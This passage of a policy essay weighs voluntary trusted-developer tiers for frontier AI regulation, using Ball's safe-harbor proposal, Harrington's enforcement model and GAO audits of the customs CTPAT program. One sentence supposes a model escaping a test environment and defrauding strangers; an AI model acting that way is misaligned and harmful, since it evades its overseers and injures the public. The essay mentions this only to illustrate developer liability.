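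1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private bodies to set safety standards. The bodies must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes its standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
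4. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. The protection doesn't cover a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can take the protection away from a developer that breaks its rules.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a negligent private body, such as one that ignores violations by the developers it certifies.

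The last step is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient private body. When a body loses its license, every developer it has certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid lax bodies and to care who else its own body certifies. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. The commission might never use it, because revoking a license could end protection for several leading developers at once.

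The safe harbor would apply only when an outside user misused a model, so a developer would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers. Developers would also still face ordinary workplace claims and claims under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.

#### Arguments for and against the safe harbor

Ball compares AI with telephone networks and electricity. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company that carried the call, and the law protects such companies because people can use their services for almost anything. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and Ball doubts that this question makes sense for a product that can assist with nearly any human activity. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran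 on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business using Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, regardless of its share of the blame.

The comparison with telephones is weaker than Ball suggests. Phone companies don't normally listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with its new classifier after the Fable 5 shutdown. A company with that much control over misuse can reasonably bear more responsibility for it. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, so the developer could take great care and still be blamed for the resulting misuse.

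A safe harbor would also leave some victims without compensation. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be broke or impossible to find, and none of Ball's seven steps creates a fund for victims. Ball points out that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation program, but not for removing them without a replacement.

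Whether liability protection improves safety depends on whether audits give developers a better incentive than the threat of lawsuits. A certified developer would have less to lose from misuse that its auditor failed to anticipate. But an auditor can demand a fix before anyone is hurt, while a court normally acts afterwards and may take years. Ball proposes keeping the existing liability system for companies that don't join, and letting developers choose which system suits them. Injured people would have no say in that choice, so it would show only which system developers prefer.

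#### How weaker versions would affect uptake

Ball considers two ways to weaken the protection. A legislature could limit it to smaller harms, such as incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Or it could replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. Ball thinks some developers might decline to join if they got only a presumption.

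Suppose that each year a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit over misuse of its models and a 1 percent chance of losing a $2 billion one. Its expected annual loss is $10 million from the smaller lawsuit and $20 million from the larger, or $30 million in total.

- A full safe harbor saves the whole $30 million.
- A safe harbor limited to harms under $500 million saves $10 million, because it doesn't cover the larger case.
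- A presumption that halves the chance of losing either case saves $15 million.

If certification costs $12 million a year, the developer would join for the full safe harbor or the presumption, but not for the limited version. In practice, it might reject the limited version even if certification were cheaper, since a $2 billion judgment could threaten its survival. But the limit has an advantage for the public, because it keeps legal pressure on developers to prevent the worst disasters. The full safe harbor would attract the most developers because it removes that pressure.

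Legal protection is probably the strongest incentive available in the United States, because even a company that can skip the government's voluntary testing would value it. But it is harder to introduce than shorter testing, because it requires a new law. Ball designed the scheme for either a state or the federal government to adopt, but prefers a federal version. A developer that sells nationwide would benefit much less from protection that applied only in one state's courts.

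### Government contracts and lighter supervision

A government could also favor trusted developers when it buys AI services. It could require the status for certain contracts, or give bidders that hold it a few extra points in a published scoring system. Companies could easily verify this benefit, and no model would get less scrutiny before its release. But it would do little for a developer that doesn't want government customers, and a developer that depends on them would in effect have to join a nominally voluntary program. Officials might also hesitate to withdraw the status from a supplier whose models their agencies used every day.

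Part of the value of trusted status could come from private customers. Ball expects frontier developers to sell large-scale automation to companies in regulated industries, where a developer's reputation matters a great deal, and suggests that a quasi-official certificate could influence developers more than an ordinary fine. This is plausible because CTPAT members gain business from importers. A bank choosing between two similar models might well pick the certified company's, if only because that choice would be easier to defend later.

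In the EU, the likely benefit is lighter supervision. Signatories of the code of practice can already expect fewer requests for information, for example. The leading developers that signed had to comply with the AI Act whether or not they signed, so their signatures don't show that lighter supervision attracted them. The benefit is also as hard to verify as a lower inspection rate, because a signatory that receives five requests in a year can't know how many it would have received otherwise. The AI Office could make this offer firmer by publishing a normal schedule of requests and a shorter one for companies that have passed an outside audit.

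### Developers that decline to join

Some developers may stay out however good the benefits are. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders objecting to reliance on voluntary commitments. They argued that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

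This is a strong argument against using a voluntary tier as the only safeguard. Customs authorities don't rely on trusted status alone, since a company outside CTPAT still has to obey customs law and faces the ordinary chance of inspection. An AI developer that stayed out of a tier would currently face far less regulation and inspection. A voluntary tier is likely to work better on top of mandatory rules than in place of them. If Congress required a review of every frontier model, developers would have much more to gain from a tier that offered a shorter review, and a company that stayed out would still get the full one.

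If audits became mandatory, there would be less reason to have a tier that rewards companies just for being audited. The regulator would have to reserve its benefits for developers that go beyond the minimum, as CTPAT does with Tier 3.

### Whether status would entrench large firms

A tier could also help the biggest developers stay ahead of smaller ones. Much of the work of qualifying is the same for companies of any size. If an audit occupies ten employees for two months, it takes up a tenth of the staff at a company of 100 but only 0.2% at a company of 5,000. Small firms' reluctance to seek AEO status suggests that this is an obstacle. If corporate customers came to expect the status, a small developer without it could lose business even if its models never needed a government review.

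The unpublished White House framework has already provoked this complaint. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of more than two dozen members in asking for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Stan recounts that the administration previewed the framework to selected companies, with smaller and open-source developers mostly absent. The coalition argued that the secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and leaves everyone else to guess at the rules. By early October, Democrats were also demanding answers about the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

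Publishing the criteria would address the most obvious unfairness, because a small company could find out what it lacked before paying to apply. But publication wouldn't make the audit cheaper, and the firms in the ICC study struggled with procedures that were already public. They also needed simpler guidance and officials with time to help them. An AI regulator could assign each small applicant a contact person, offer a trial assessment, and accept evidence the company had already prepared for another government. A government that wanted more competition could also pay part of the audit fee.

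The help should make it cheaper for a company to prove that it is safe, without lowering the standard it has to meet. A customs authority can reasonably ask less of a small importer because it moves less cargo, but a small AI developer's size doesn't justify weaker safeguards if its model could cause great harm. Small developers whose models fall below the threshold for review have no wait to shorten, so a tier that offered only faster review would benefit only their larger competitors. The June order leaves some small developers in this position, at least for now, since R&D World describes cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones as below the order's threshold.

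Ball proposes licensing several private bodies, so that startups and open-weight developers could each have one with standards suited to them. This would help with problems that guidance can't solve. Open-weight developers, for example, often can't monitor how people use their models, so a standard that required monitoring would exclude them. But a specialised body would also depend on a small group of clients for its income, and might not want to turn any of them away. The commission would need to check that the body's standards differed for technical reasons and weren't just easier to meet.

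Giving trusted developers priority in the review queue makes other developers wait longer, but giving them shorter reviews as well can reduce the wait for everyone. Suppose a regulator has one team of experts, who take 30 days to review a model, and a trusted developer and a newcomer submit models on the same day. If the team picks the order at random, the newcomer waits 45 days on average, because it waits 30 days if it goes first and 60 if it goes second. If the trusted developer always goes first, the newcomer always waits 60 days. But if the trusted developer goes first and its review takes only 10 days, the newcomer waits 40 days, which is less than its average wait under random order.

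## Deciding how many checks to remove

A regulator that inspects a company less because of its good record saves work, but also gives the company more opportunity to cheat. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in environmental enforcement. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221 each. Fines that small should deter almost nobody, yet firms complied most of the time. To explain this, the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that regulators can get more deterrence out of a limited fine if they sort firms into two groups and move them between the groups according to their record.

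### Harrington's two groups

Harrington assumes that the regulator can't set fines as high as it likes. Statutes often cap them, the public may find severe but rarely used penalties unfair, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Heyes adds that some corporations reduce what they can be made to pay by putting their riskiest operations into a subsidiary with few assets.

In the model, the regulator divides firms into a trusted group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. If inspectors find a violation at a trusted firm, the firm moves to the strict group. If they find a firm in the strict group complying, it has a chance of moving back. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory, and the values below come from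 that paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of complying for one period | 200 |
| *p₁*, *p₂* | Chance of inspection in the trusted and strict groups | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| *F₁*, *F₂* | Fine for a violation in the trusted and strict groups | 50 and 300 |
| *u* | Chance that a strict-group firm returns to the trusted group after an inspection finds it complying | 0.9 |
| *β* | How much the firm values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |

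If a firm in the strict group thinks only about this period's fine, it compares the 200 it would spend on complying with an expected fine of 0.5 × 300 = 150, and violates. A firm that also thinks about the future complies if

*c ≤ p₂F₂ + βup₂(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β(1 − p₁))*

The first term is the expected fine, and the second is the value of a chance to return to the trusted group. For a firm that would otherwise violate in both groups, returning cuts the expected fine by 140 per period, from 150 to 10. The firm can expect to stay there for a while, so the move is worth 140 ÷ 0.28 = 500. Complying now gives it a 45 percent chance of moving next period, which is worth 202.50 after discounting. The firm will therefore comply at any cost up to 352.50, more than twice the expected fine. Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage."

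Leverage depends on how much the firm cares about its future. If *β* drops to 0.5, the limit falls from 352.50 to 202.50. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies usually do care, because their profits depend on a stream of new products that the same regulator must approve. AI developers also always have another model coming. But a developer that is running out of money, or thinks its next model will decide the race with its competitors, might give little weight to how officials will treat the one after that.

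### Why trusted firms may still cheat

In Harrington's model, regulators have leverage over firms in the strict group. A trusted firm always complies only if complying costs it no more than *p₁F₁*, which is 10 in the example. If complying costs 200, the firm does better by violating until inspectors catch it, complying until it regains trusted status, and then violating again. Demotion doesn't deter it enough, because at worst it then pays for a while the 200 that a firm that always complies pays every period.

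A firm that follows this strategy spends about 69 percent of its time in the trusted group, where it violates the rules, and 31 percent in the strict group, where it complies. The regulator inspects the firm in about 29 percent of periods on average. This still produces more compliance than inspecting every firm at that rate. Under uniform inspection, even if the regulator always charged the full fine of 300, the expected fine would be only 88, and a firm with a compliance cost of 200 would never comply.

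Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that sorting firms into groups has no advantage over inspecting them all at the same rate if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. Friesen's scheme needs even fewer inspections than Harrington's. It moves firms into the strict group at random, lets them out only after an inspection finds them complying, and never inspects the trusted group. Firms violate while they are trusted, and the regulator accepts this because it only aims for partial compliance. Friesen suggests that for toxic substances the goal may have to be full compliance, and the same is true of safeguards against an AI model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

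A vetted-developer tier could deter trusted firms better than Harrington's scheme does, because a developer that lost its status would lose faster reviews as well as facing more inspections. Suppose that this costs the firm an extra amount *B* in every period it spends in the strict group. If it would otherwise comply in both groups, it has no reason to cheat while trusted as long as

*c ≤ p₁F₁ + βp₁B / (1 − β(1 − up₂))*

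With *B* at 200 and the other values as before, the right-hand side is only about 81, so a firm with a cost of 200 still cheats. Losing its status does little to deter it because it can expect to regain that status in about two periods. If *u* is 0.1 instead of 0.9, regaining status takes about 20 periods on average, the right-hand side rises to about 258, and the firm complies. A slower return therefore makes trusted firms more likely to comply, but if the benefits are small, it also makes firms that have already lost their status less likely to comply. In Harrington's original model, which has no *B*, the same change in *u* cuts the highest cost at which a strict-group firm complies from 352.50 to 172.50.

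The chance of inspection, *p₁*, multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so if the regulator stops checking trusted developers altogether, the threat of losing status has no deterrent effect, however valuable the status is.

### Laboratory and field evidence

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates at Purdue University each make 61 choices between complying and violating, for real money. With the values in the table, students in the trusted group violated 89 percent of the time. Those in the strict group violated 37 percent of the time, although the model predicts they never would. The strict group's rate rose to 49 percent when the chance of returning to the trusted group was only 10 percent. The students responded to the incentives in the direction Harrington expected, but much less sharply. Even when complying cost only 7, which made it always the more profitable choice, 17 percent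 of choices in the trusted group were violations. Companies have lawyers and more time to think than students do, but their employees also make mistakes that can't be predicted from incentives.

Evidence from real factories is more encouraging. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studies enforcement of US air pollution law, using over 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants. The Environmental Protection Agency labels the worst offenders high priority violators, then inspects them more and fines them more heavily. One Texas refinery was given the label in 2011 after workers wrongly closed a valve and caused a leak. When it had another minor release the next year, regulators doubled the fine. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring. Using a model fitted to the data, the paper estimates that if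 regulators ignored plants' compliance histories, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent with fines held constant, or fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage constant.

These results support inspecting a company more often after a violation. They provide less evidence about inspecting good performers below the ordinary rate, because plants in good standing could still expect regular inspections. The benefit of a vetted-developer tier would depend on that reduction in inspections.

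Other research casts doubt on whether losing a label is enough to change behavior. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut violations across a state by an average of two-thirds in the following year. An additional inspection had a comparatively small effect, and penalties other than fines had no detectable effect. Losing trusted status would probably matter more to a developer than a warning letter if the status saved weeks of waiting, but it might not if the status carried only prestige.

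*Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers a rival explanation for why firms comply when fines are low, which is that the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm must follow two rules that each cost 15 to obey, and the largest fine for breaking either is 10. The firm will break both. If the agency offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm will accept, because it can pay 15 to avoid 20 in fines. Low fines and high compliance therefore don't show that regulators are using Harrington's groups. A deal like this could be sensible for AI if officials excused minor paperwork violations in return for better safety testing, but it would be dangerous if they overlooked failures in the testing itself.

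Friesen reports two further criticisms of Harrington's model. Firms with identical costs end up controlling pollution by different amounts, which wastes money, and the results may not hold when the regulator doesn't know each firm's costs. An AI regulator wouldn't know how much a developer could save by cutting a safety test short.

Inspected firms can also change how easy they are to inspect. Heyes describes how a plant might add clean but useless areas so that an inspector who samples at random is less likely to find the dirty one. More frequent inspections encourage this, and more thorough ones discourage it. Heyes therefore favors fewer but more thorough checks than the standard theory recommends. An AI developer could similarly give reviewers a lot of tidy documentation and little access to the model.

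### How much a clean record should lower suspicion

Harrington's regulator moves firms by rule and never has to judge which ones are honest. An official deciding whether to trust a developer does have to judge, and Bayes' rule shows how far a clean record should change the official's mind:

*P(careless | clean record) = P(careless) × P(clean record | careless) / P(clean record)*

How many checks to remove depends mainly on how likely a careless company would be to get a clean record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a weak audit, in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three audits.

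Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is careless, meaning that one of its 20 controls is faulty. Suppose also that a careful developer always passes an audit. A careless one passes a single audit 68 percent of the time. After one clean audit, the chance that the developer is careless is 0.2 × 0.68 ÷ (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8) = 14.5 percent. Three clean audits bring it down to 7.3 percent. If the auditor had checked all 20 controls, one clean audit would have brought it down to 4.8 percent, so one thorough audit is better evidence than three partial ones. The calculation assumes that each audit gives the auditor a fresh chance to find the fault. If the auditor's method can't detect a certain kind of fault, repeating the audit provides no more evidence about whether the developer has it.

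A record can also be clean because nobody looked. Heyes points out that "compliant" is usually the default category, which means only that the agency hasn't shown otherwise. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a version of this problem in which some firms always comply, others comply when it suits them, and the inspector may lack the capacity to audit reliably. If officials can't tell whether a clean record reflects good conduct or a lack of audits, they shouldn't give the developer much credit for it.

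Customs authorities can learn faster because importers send so many shipments. Suppose that 5 percent of a careless importer's containers have a visible security fault, and that officials start with the same 20 percent suspicion. If they open 100 containers and find nothing wrong, their suspicion should fall to about 0.15 percent. Officials have far fewer chances to observe AI developers. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 23 flagship releases by seven major labs in the first half of 2026, an average rate of between six and seven a year per lab. If a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of a visible incident with each release, seven releases without one should lower suspicion only from 20 to about 15 percent.

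A record of safe releases is almost useless for judging the risk of rare disasters. If a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each release, seven safe releases lower the probability that the developer is careless from 20 to 19.9 percent. The earlier models were also weaker than the next one will be, so their record may be poor evidence of what it can do. Audits of safeguards and practices are much better evidence, because they can find a fault before it causes harm.

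### Random checks on a handful of releases

Continuing some random checks reminds trusted companies that they could still lose their status, and gives officials new evidence about them. These checks work well in customs. An importer that sends 1,000 containers a year and faces a 10 percent random inspection rate can expect 100 inspections. If 20 of its containers have a serious fault, inspectors have an 88 percent chance of opening at least one of them.

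The same 10 percent rate would provide very little scrutiny of AI releases. At the median gap of 49 days between releases, a developer would face a full review once every 490 days on average, or about every 16 months. A developer with seven releases in a year would have a 48 percent chance of no full review that year. If one of the seven were dangerous, it would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the public without a full review.

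Deterrence would be weak too. Suppose a developer can save $5 million on a release by cutting corners, and a full review would detect this half the time. If 10 percent of releases get a full review, the developer's chance of getting caught is 5 percent. Losing its status would have to cost the developer more than $100 million before the threat alone made cheating unprofitable.

Unlike customs authorities, AI regulators could review everything. At the pace Segreto reports, all seven labs would make about 46 flagship releases a year, some of them in China. If each review took one team 30 days, four teams could review every one. The experts would be expensive and hard to find, and the count leaves out smaller updates. But a regulator with enough money could do it, so the main reason to skip reviews would have to be the delay they cause developers.

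### When one missed case may be catastrophic

A review is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Let *r* be the chance that a release has a dangerous fault, *d* the chance that a review finds it, *H* the harm if the fault is not found, and *C* the cost of the review, including the delay. The review is then worthwhile if *r × d × H > C*.

Suppose a full review costs $5 million and finds half of all dangerous faults. Such a fault appears in 5 percent of releases from careless developers and 0.5 percent from careful ones. If officials think a developer is 20 percent likely to be careless, then *r*, the chance that its release has a dangerous fault, is 1.4 percent. After three clean audits like those above, *r* falls to about 0.8 percent.

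| Harm from a missed fault | Expected saving from reviewing an unaudited developer | Expected saving from reviewing an audited one | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | For neither |
| $1 billion | $7 million | $4.1 million | Only for the unaudited developer |
| $100 billion | $700 million | $414 million | For both |

The clean audits affect whether a developer needs the full review only if the possible harm is between about $0.7 billion and $1.2 billion. No developer needs the review if the harm is below that range, and all of them do if it is above. These numbers are invented, but a wide range of other values would give the same pattern, because good practices reduce the risk without removing it.

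Customs faces a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Bakshi and Gans (2010), in *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, cite an estimate that a nuclear explosion in a port could cost $55 billion to $220 billion, excluding the value of lives lost. In the port procedure they describe, every arriving container goes through a quick passive screening, which may include radiation detectors, whether or not its owner belongs to CTPAT. Members get relief from the slower second stage, in which officers x-ray or unpack some containers. Bakshi and Gans conclude that CBP must still audit members, who could otherwise take the benefits and neglect their security. US lawmakers wanted to go further and have every container scanned. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2014) report that the most common objection was congestion, and that the homeland security secretary planned to postpone the requirement by two years.

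Some customs models do allow an inspection-free lane. *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş, 2022) models an adversary who looks at each firm's security before deciding whose containers to infiltrate. Customs can stop inspecting members that protect their cargo well enough, because the adversary has no reason to target them. The same reasoning could apply to the theft of an AI model's weights, since a thief might also choose the lab with the weakest security. It doesn't apply to a dangerous ability that emerges during training, because that can happen without an outsider breaking in.

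The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to keep checks. In Harrington's model, the regulator catches a firm, demotes it and gets better behavior later, which is acceptable if the first violation does limited damage. If that violation kills thousands of people, demotion comes too late, and the developer may not be able to pay for even a small part of the harm. A developer can sometimes partly reverse a release, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June. But it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or make a user forget instructions for a weapon.

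But a regulator can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. Carpenter and Ezell explain why AI regulators would struggle to quantify the risk. Drug regulators mostly know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how common they are. For the most advanced AI, nobody has a comparable list of harms or reliable probabilities for them. This uncertainty weakens the case for relying on a developer's record, but it also raises doubts about the reviews. If reviewers don't know what to look for, *d* could be close to zero, and a month's delay would add very little safety. An agency should therefore have to show that a test can detect a specific danger before making every developer wait for the results.

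### Lighter review that keeps the safety tests

One reply is that officials shouldn't depend on releases for evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should also cover activities such as protecting algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders. They expect that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training, before a release review could find them. Continuous checks would also give officials many more observations. An auditor who sampled records of safety tests, access to model weights and incident responses every week could learn more in a year than from seven releases. The EU's new "Trust and Check" status takes a similar approach to traders.

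Continuous checks are good at finding careless habits and would make cheating harder to hide, but they can't replace tests of the model itself. They would also be a heavy burden, and a developer might reasonably prefer an occasional 30-day wait to a permanent auditor in its offices.

A second option is to remove duplicate paperwork but keep every safety test. A trusted developer could describe its security and governance once a year instead of with every model, and several agencies could accept the same file. This carries little risk, because regulators learn almost nothing about a new model from an unchanged description of the company. Customs treats radiation screening and document checks differently for much the same reason. But companies might not find this attractive enough to join, particularly if the tests cause most of the delay.

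Officials could also give every new model a short standard test, and allow lighter review only for those with few new abilities. This is the most promising way to save time because it removes checks where they are least likely to find a problem. The amount of computing power used in training would be a poorer guide than a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in a California bill of that year.

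These approaches work better together. Suppose a trusted developer releases seven models a year, and the short test shows that two of them have much greater dangerous abilities than before. Those two get a full review regardless of the developer's status. Each of the other five has a 20 percent chance of a full review, and officials make the random draw only after the developer has submitted the finished model. The developer can expect three full reviews a year instead of seven, and its annual file covers the repeated paperwork.

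The random reviews would also show how well the short test works. If one of them found a serious danger that the short test had missed, officials would know not to rely on that test for any developer, even one with a perfect record. Until then, a dangerous model that passed the short test would have an 80 percent chance of reaching the public without a full review. A regulator that couldn't accept that risk would have to give every major release a full review and limit the benefits of status to less paperwork and a faster start.

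## Checking applicants: how customs authorities did it

Officials can rely on a company's clean record only if someone has looked hard for faults. We know how hard customs staff looked in CTPAT because congressional auditors examined the program in 2005, 2008, 2017 and 2026. CBP fixed much of what the auditors criticised, but each new audit found other weaknesses.

### 2005: benefits before checks

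When CBP launched the program, a company could start receiving benefits as soon as it sent in a signed agreement, before anyone had reviewed its security profile. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) reports that in February 2004 CBP began withholding benefits until it had reviewed the profile and, for importers, vetted the company's record. About 20 percent of applications fell short at first, but CBP worked with companies until their profiles were acceptable instead of rejecting them for weak ones. A company could fix its profile by improving its security or just by describing it better, and CBP would have to visit to tell which it had done.

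CBP validated few of the companies it certified. It had planned to validate every member within three years of certification, but membership grew from about 1,700 in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004. In August 2004 it had 40 specialists for the work, with 24 field managers available to help. By November it had validated 409 companies, 147 of them importers, out of about 4,200 it had certified. CBP dropped the three-year goal without setting a new one. Instead, it ranked members by factors such as import volume and past violations, and visited as many as it could. Ranking members is a sensible way to ration visits, but it doesn't show how many visits are enough.

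The validations were also shallow. The specialist and the company agreed on what to examine and where, and the validation usually covered only a few of the measures in the company's profile. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation. It discouraged specialists from using a set checklist because it didn't want to appear to be auditing companies. One major retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, yet the validation team reviewed facilities in Central America. GAO concluded that the process was "not rigorous enough to achieve its stated purpose", which was to ensure that members' security measures were reliable, accurate and effective.

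It is hard to know how typical the retailer's case was. GAO had intended to examine a random sample of files, but CBP's database was too unreliable. More than a third of its entries for validation dates were incomplete. CBP selected six files itself and later provided eight more, most of which contained little beyond the agreement, the profile and the final report. CBP had no reason to show auditors its worst files, so there may have been worse cases than the retailer's.

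CBP generally agreed with the recommendations but disputed the emphasis. It described CTPAT as a voluntary partnership, not a way to check that importers comply with a regulation. It also argued that the auditors had given too little weight to certification, vetting and the random inspections that members' cargo still faced, and that the United States can hardly regulate security in other countries. GAO changed the report's title but kept its conclusion that, because members get fewer inspections, CBP has to verify that they deserve this benefit. GAO's argument is stronger, because CBP couldn't force a company to accept a visit but could always have made the benefits depend on one.

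### 2008: more visits, little follow-up

Three years later, the program looked much better. CBP had increased its specialists from 41 to 156, and by the end of 2007 it had validated 6,290 of the 7,948 companies it had certified, or 79 percent. It had also introduced the benefit tiers and replaced its general guidelines with minimum criteria for nine of the ten types of business. Under the old guidelines, for example, a foreign manufacturer had to work with its business partners to ensure they had security measures. The new criteria required a written, verifiable process for selecting those partners, which is much easier for a specialist to check.

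A site visit lasted 4 to 12 hours, according to GAO, and included a tour of the facility. CBP introduced an electronic questionnaire in March 2006 to make visits more consistent. Its three versions ranged from about 250 lines to more than 900. To complete the shortest version during a four-hour visit, a specialist would have had to spend less than a minute on each line.

In practice, specialists chose which questions to answer, and the software recorded "no" for every question they skipped. A "no" could mean that a security measure was missing, that it didn't apply to the company, or that nobody had asked about it. GAO couldn't analyse the answers from its sample of 329 validations that used the questionnaire.

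Even a careful visit couldn't show that the measures worked. Testing them directly might involve trying to get an unauthorised package into a container. CBP considered direct testing impractical because the program was voluntary and CBP had limited staff and no jurisdiction over foreign companies. CBP could have made more use of members' own audits and inspections, which the questionnaire asked about. But it didn't require its specialists to consider the results, and the 11 specialists GAO interviewed didn't consider them.

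Almost every company passed validation, with CBP suspending or removing only 146 of 6,290, or 2.3 percent. The earlier paperwork review may have kept out the weakest applicants, but a company could also pass with serious work left to do. GAO examined three validation letters that a senior CBP official had provided as typical. In two of them, CBP told the company that it qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 but had to make changes, such as setting up a system to detect abuse of its computers. The letters didn't make the benefits conditional on these changes.

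CBP also didn't make sure that the changes happened. It encouraged specialists to track them but didn't require anyone to verify them or return to the problem site at the next validation. The senior official agreed that CBP could do more, but noted that specialists used their discretion and considered how severe each shortfall was. Some discretion is reasonable, since a missing visitor log matters less than a broken fence. But without a record of whether the company had fixed the problems, managers couldn't tell whether specialists were using their discretion well.

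The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, accepted all the findings. It promised to provide a questionnaire without the default "no", issue an instruction to ask members for their own audits, and adopt a policy on following up required changes. By the 2017 audit, CBP had carried out the recommendations, and members had to respond to adverse findings within 90 days.

### A trial of private validators

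CBP also tried using private firms for some validations. The Chinese government didn't let CBP staff into the country to validate supply chains, so companies that imported only from China couldn't reach the higher tiers. The SAFE Port Act required a one-year trial of third-party validators, and CBP started one for China in May 2007. CBP identified 11 qualified firms, which had to carry liability insurance, sign confidentiality agreements and have no conflicts of interest. An importer that bought at least 75 percent of its goods from China could hire one at its own expense. The firm would collect the evidence, and CBP would still decide the tier.

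By December 2007, 14 of the 304 eligible companies had expressed interest, and only one had gone through a validation. A DHS official told a Senate committee that companies worried mainly about the cost and about sharing business data with an outside firm. The trial had run for only about seven months by then, but interest was so low that most companies evidently didn't think a higher tier was worth those drawbacks.

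The trial would have had problems even if more companies had joined. CBP didn't give the private firms its questionnaire, so each firm developed its own way of recording findings. CBP planned to copy the results into its system, but GAO found that CBP had no standard procedure for reviewing them and, because so few companies had joined, no plans to write one.

Ball's safe harbor and the FRONTIER Act would both rely on private assessors. A frontier AI developer could afford the assessor's fee more easily than most importers, but it would probably worry more about confidentiality. An importer mainly risks exposing its suppliers and routes, while a developer might have to show an outside firm its unreleased models and research methods. A legislature could solve low uptake by making assessments mandatory, but developers would still need assurance that assessors could protect their secrets.

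### 2017: unreliable records

In August 2015 CBP introduced a new version of the Portal, its database of member records. When officials transferred a member to another specialist, the system sometimes changed the member's certification date, so specialists couldn't rely on it to identify which companies were due for an annual review. The initial work plan for 2016 had inaccurate numbers of validations, and each specialist had to check old documents by hand for the 80 to 100 members assigned to them.

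Problems with the system also forced some specialists to write their reports offline and paste them in section by section. Some members couldn't open the reports that listed their security failings, so CBP gave them more than the usual 90 days to respond. CBP's technical staff attributed the problems to unclear requirements and inadequate testing, and some of their repairs caused new faults.

Validations continued despite these problems. Field offices kept their own records, and GAO verified that they were tracking completed validations. But each office had developed its own method, because headquarters had never issued a standard one. DHS agreed to fix this, and by December 2017 CBP had shown that all field offices were using the same procedure, according to GAO. The bad data did more harm to the benefits side of the program, because CBP couldn't tell whether members were receiving their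 benefits.

### 2026: criteria that CBP rarely updated

The SAFE Port Act requires CBP to review its minimum security criteria at least once a year and update them as necessary. CBP officials told GAO that an update in 2020 was the first since the agency set the original requirements in 2001. This seems to conflict with the 2008 audit, which lists new criteria for nine types of business between March 2005 and November 2007. The officials may have treated those as the original requirements. Even if so, the importers' criteria went about 15 years without an update.

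CBP didn't begin regular reviews after 2020 either. Officials said staff had since reviewed the criteria for some industries, but they couldn't provide documents showing this. Staff had also worked with rail carriers on certain security risks, but hadn't updated the rail criteria as of June 2025. The officials explained that the program had no formal process for annual reviews.

Old criteria weaken even a thorough validation. A specialist can confirm that a company meets every requirement but may miss a smuggling method that became common after CBP wrote the requirements. AI developers' safeguards could become outdated much faster. If a regulator updated its criteria only every 15 years, it would in effect judge new models by what people knew before large language models existed.

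GAO also found that CBP lacked the annual plan that the act requires for matching the program's staff and money to its workload. CBP planned its validations but not its incident investigations, partly because officials didn't expect members to be involved in any incidents. DHS replied that the program had met its requirement for an annual revalidation plan. GAO answered that this was a separate requirement and revised its recommendation to make that clear. DHS then accepted it, along with the other five.

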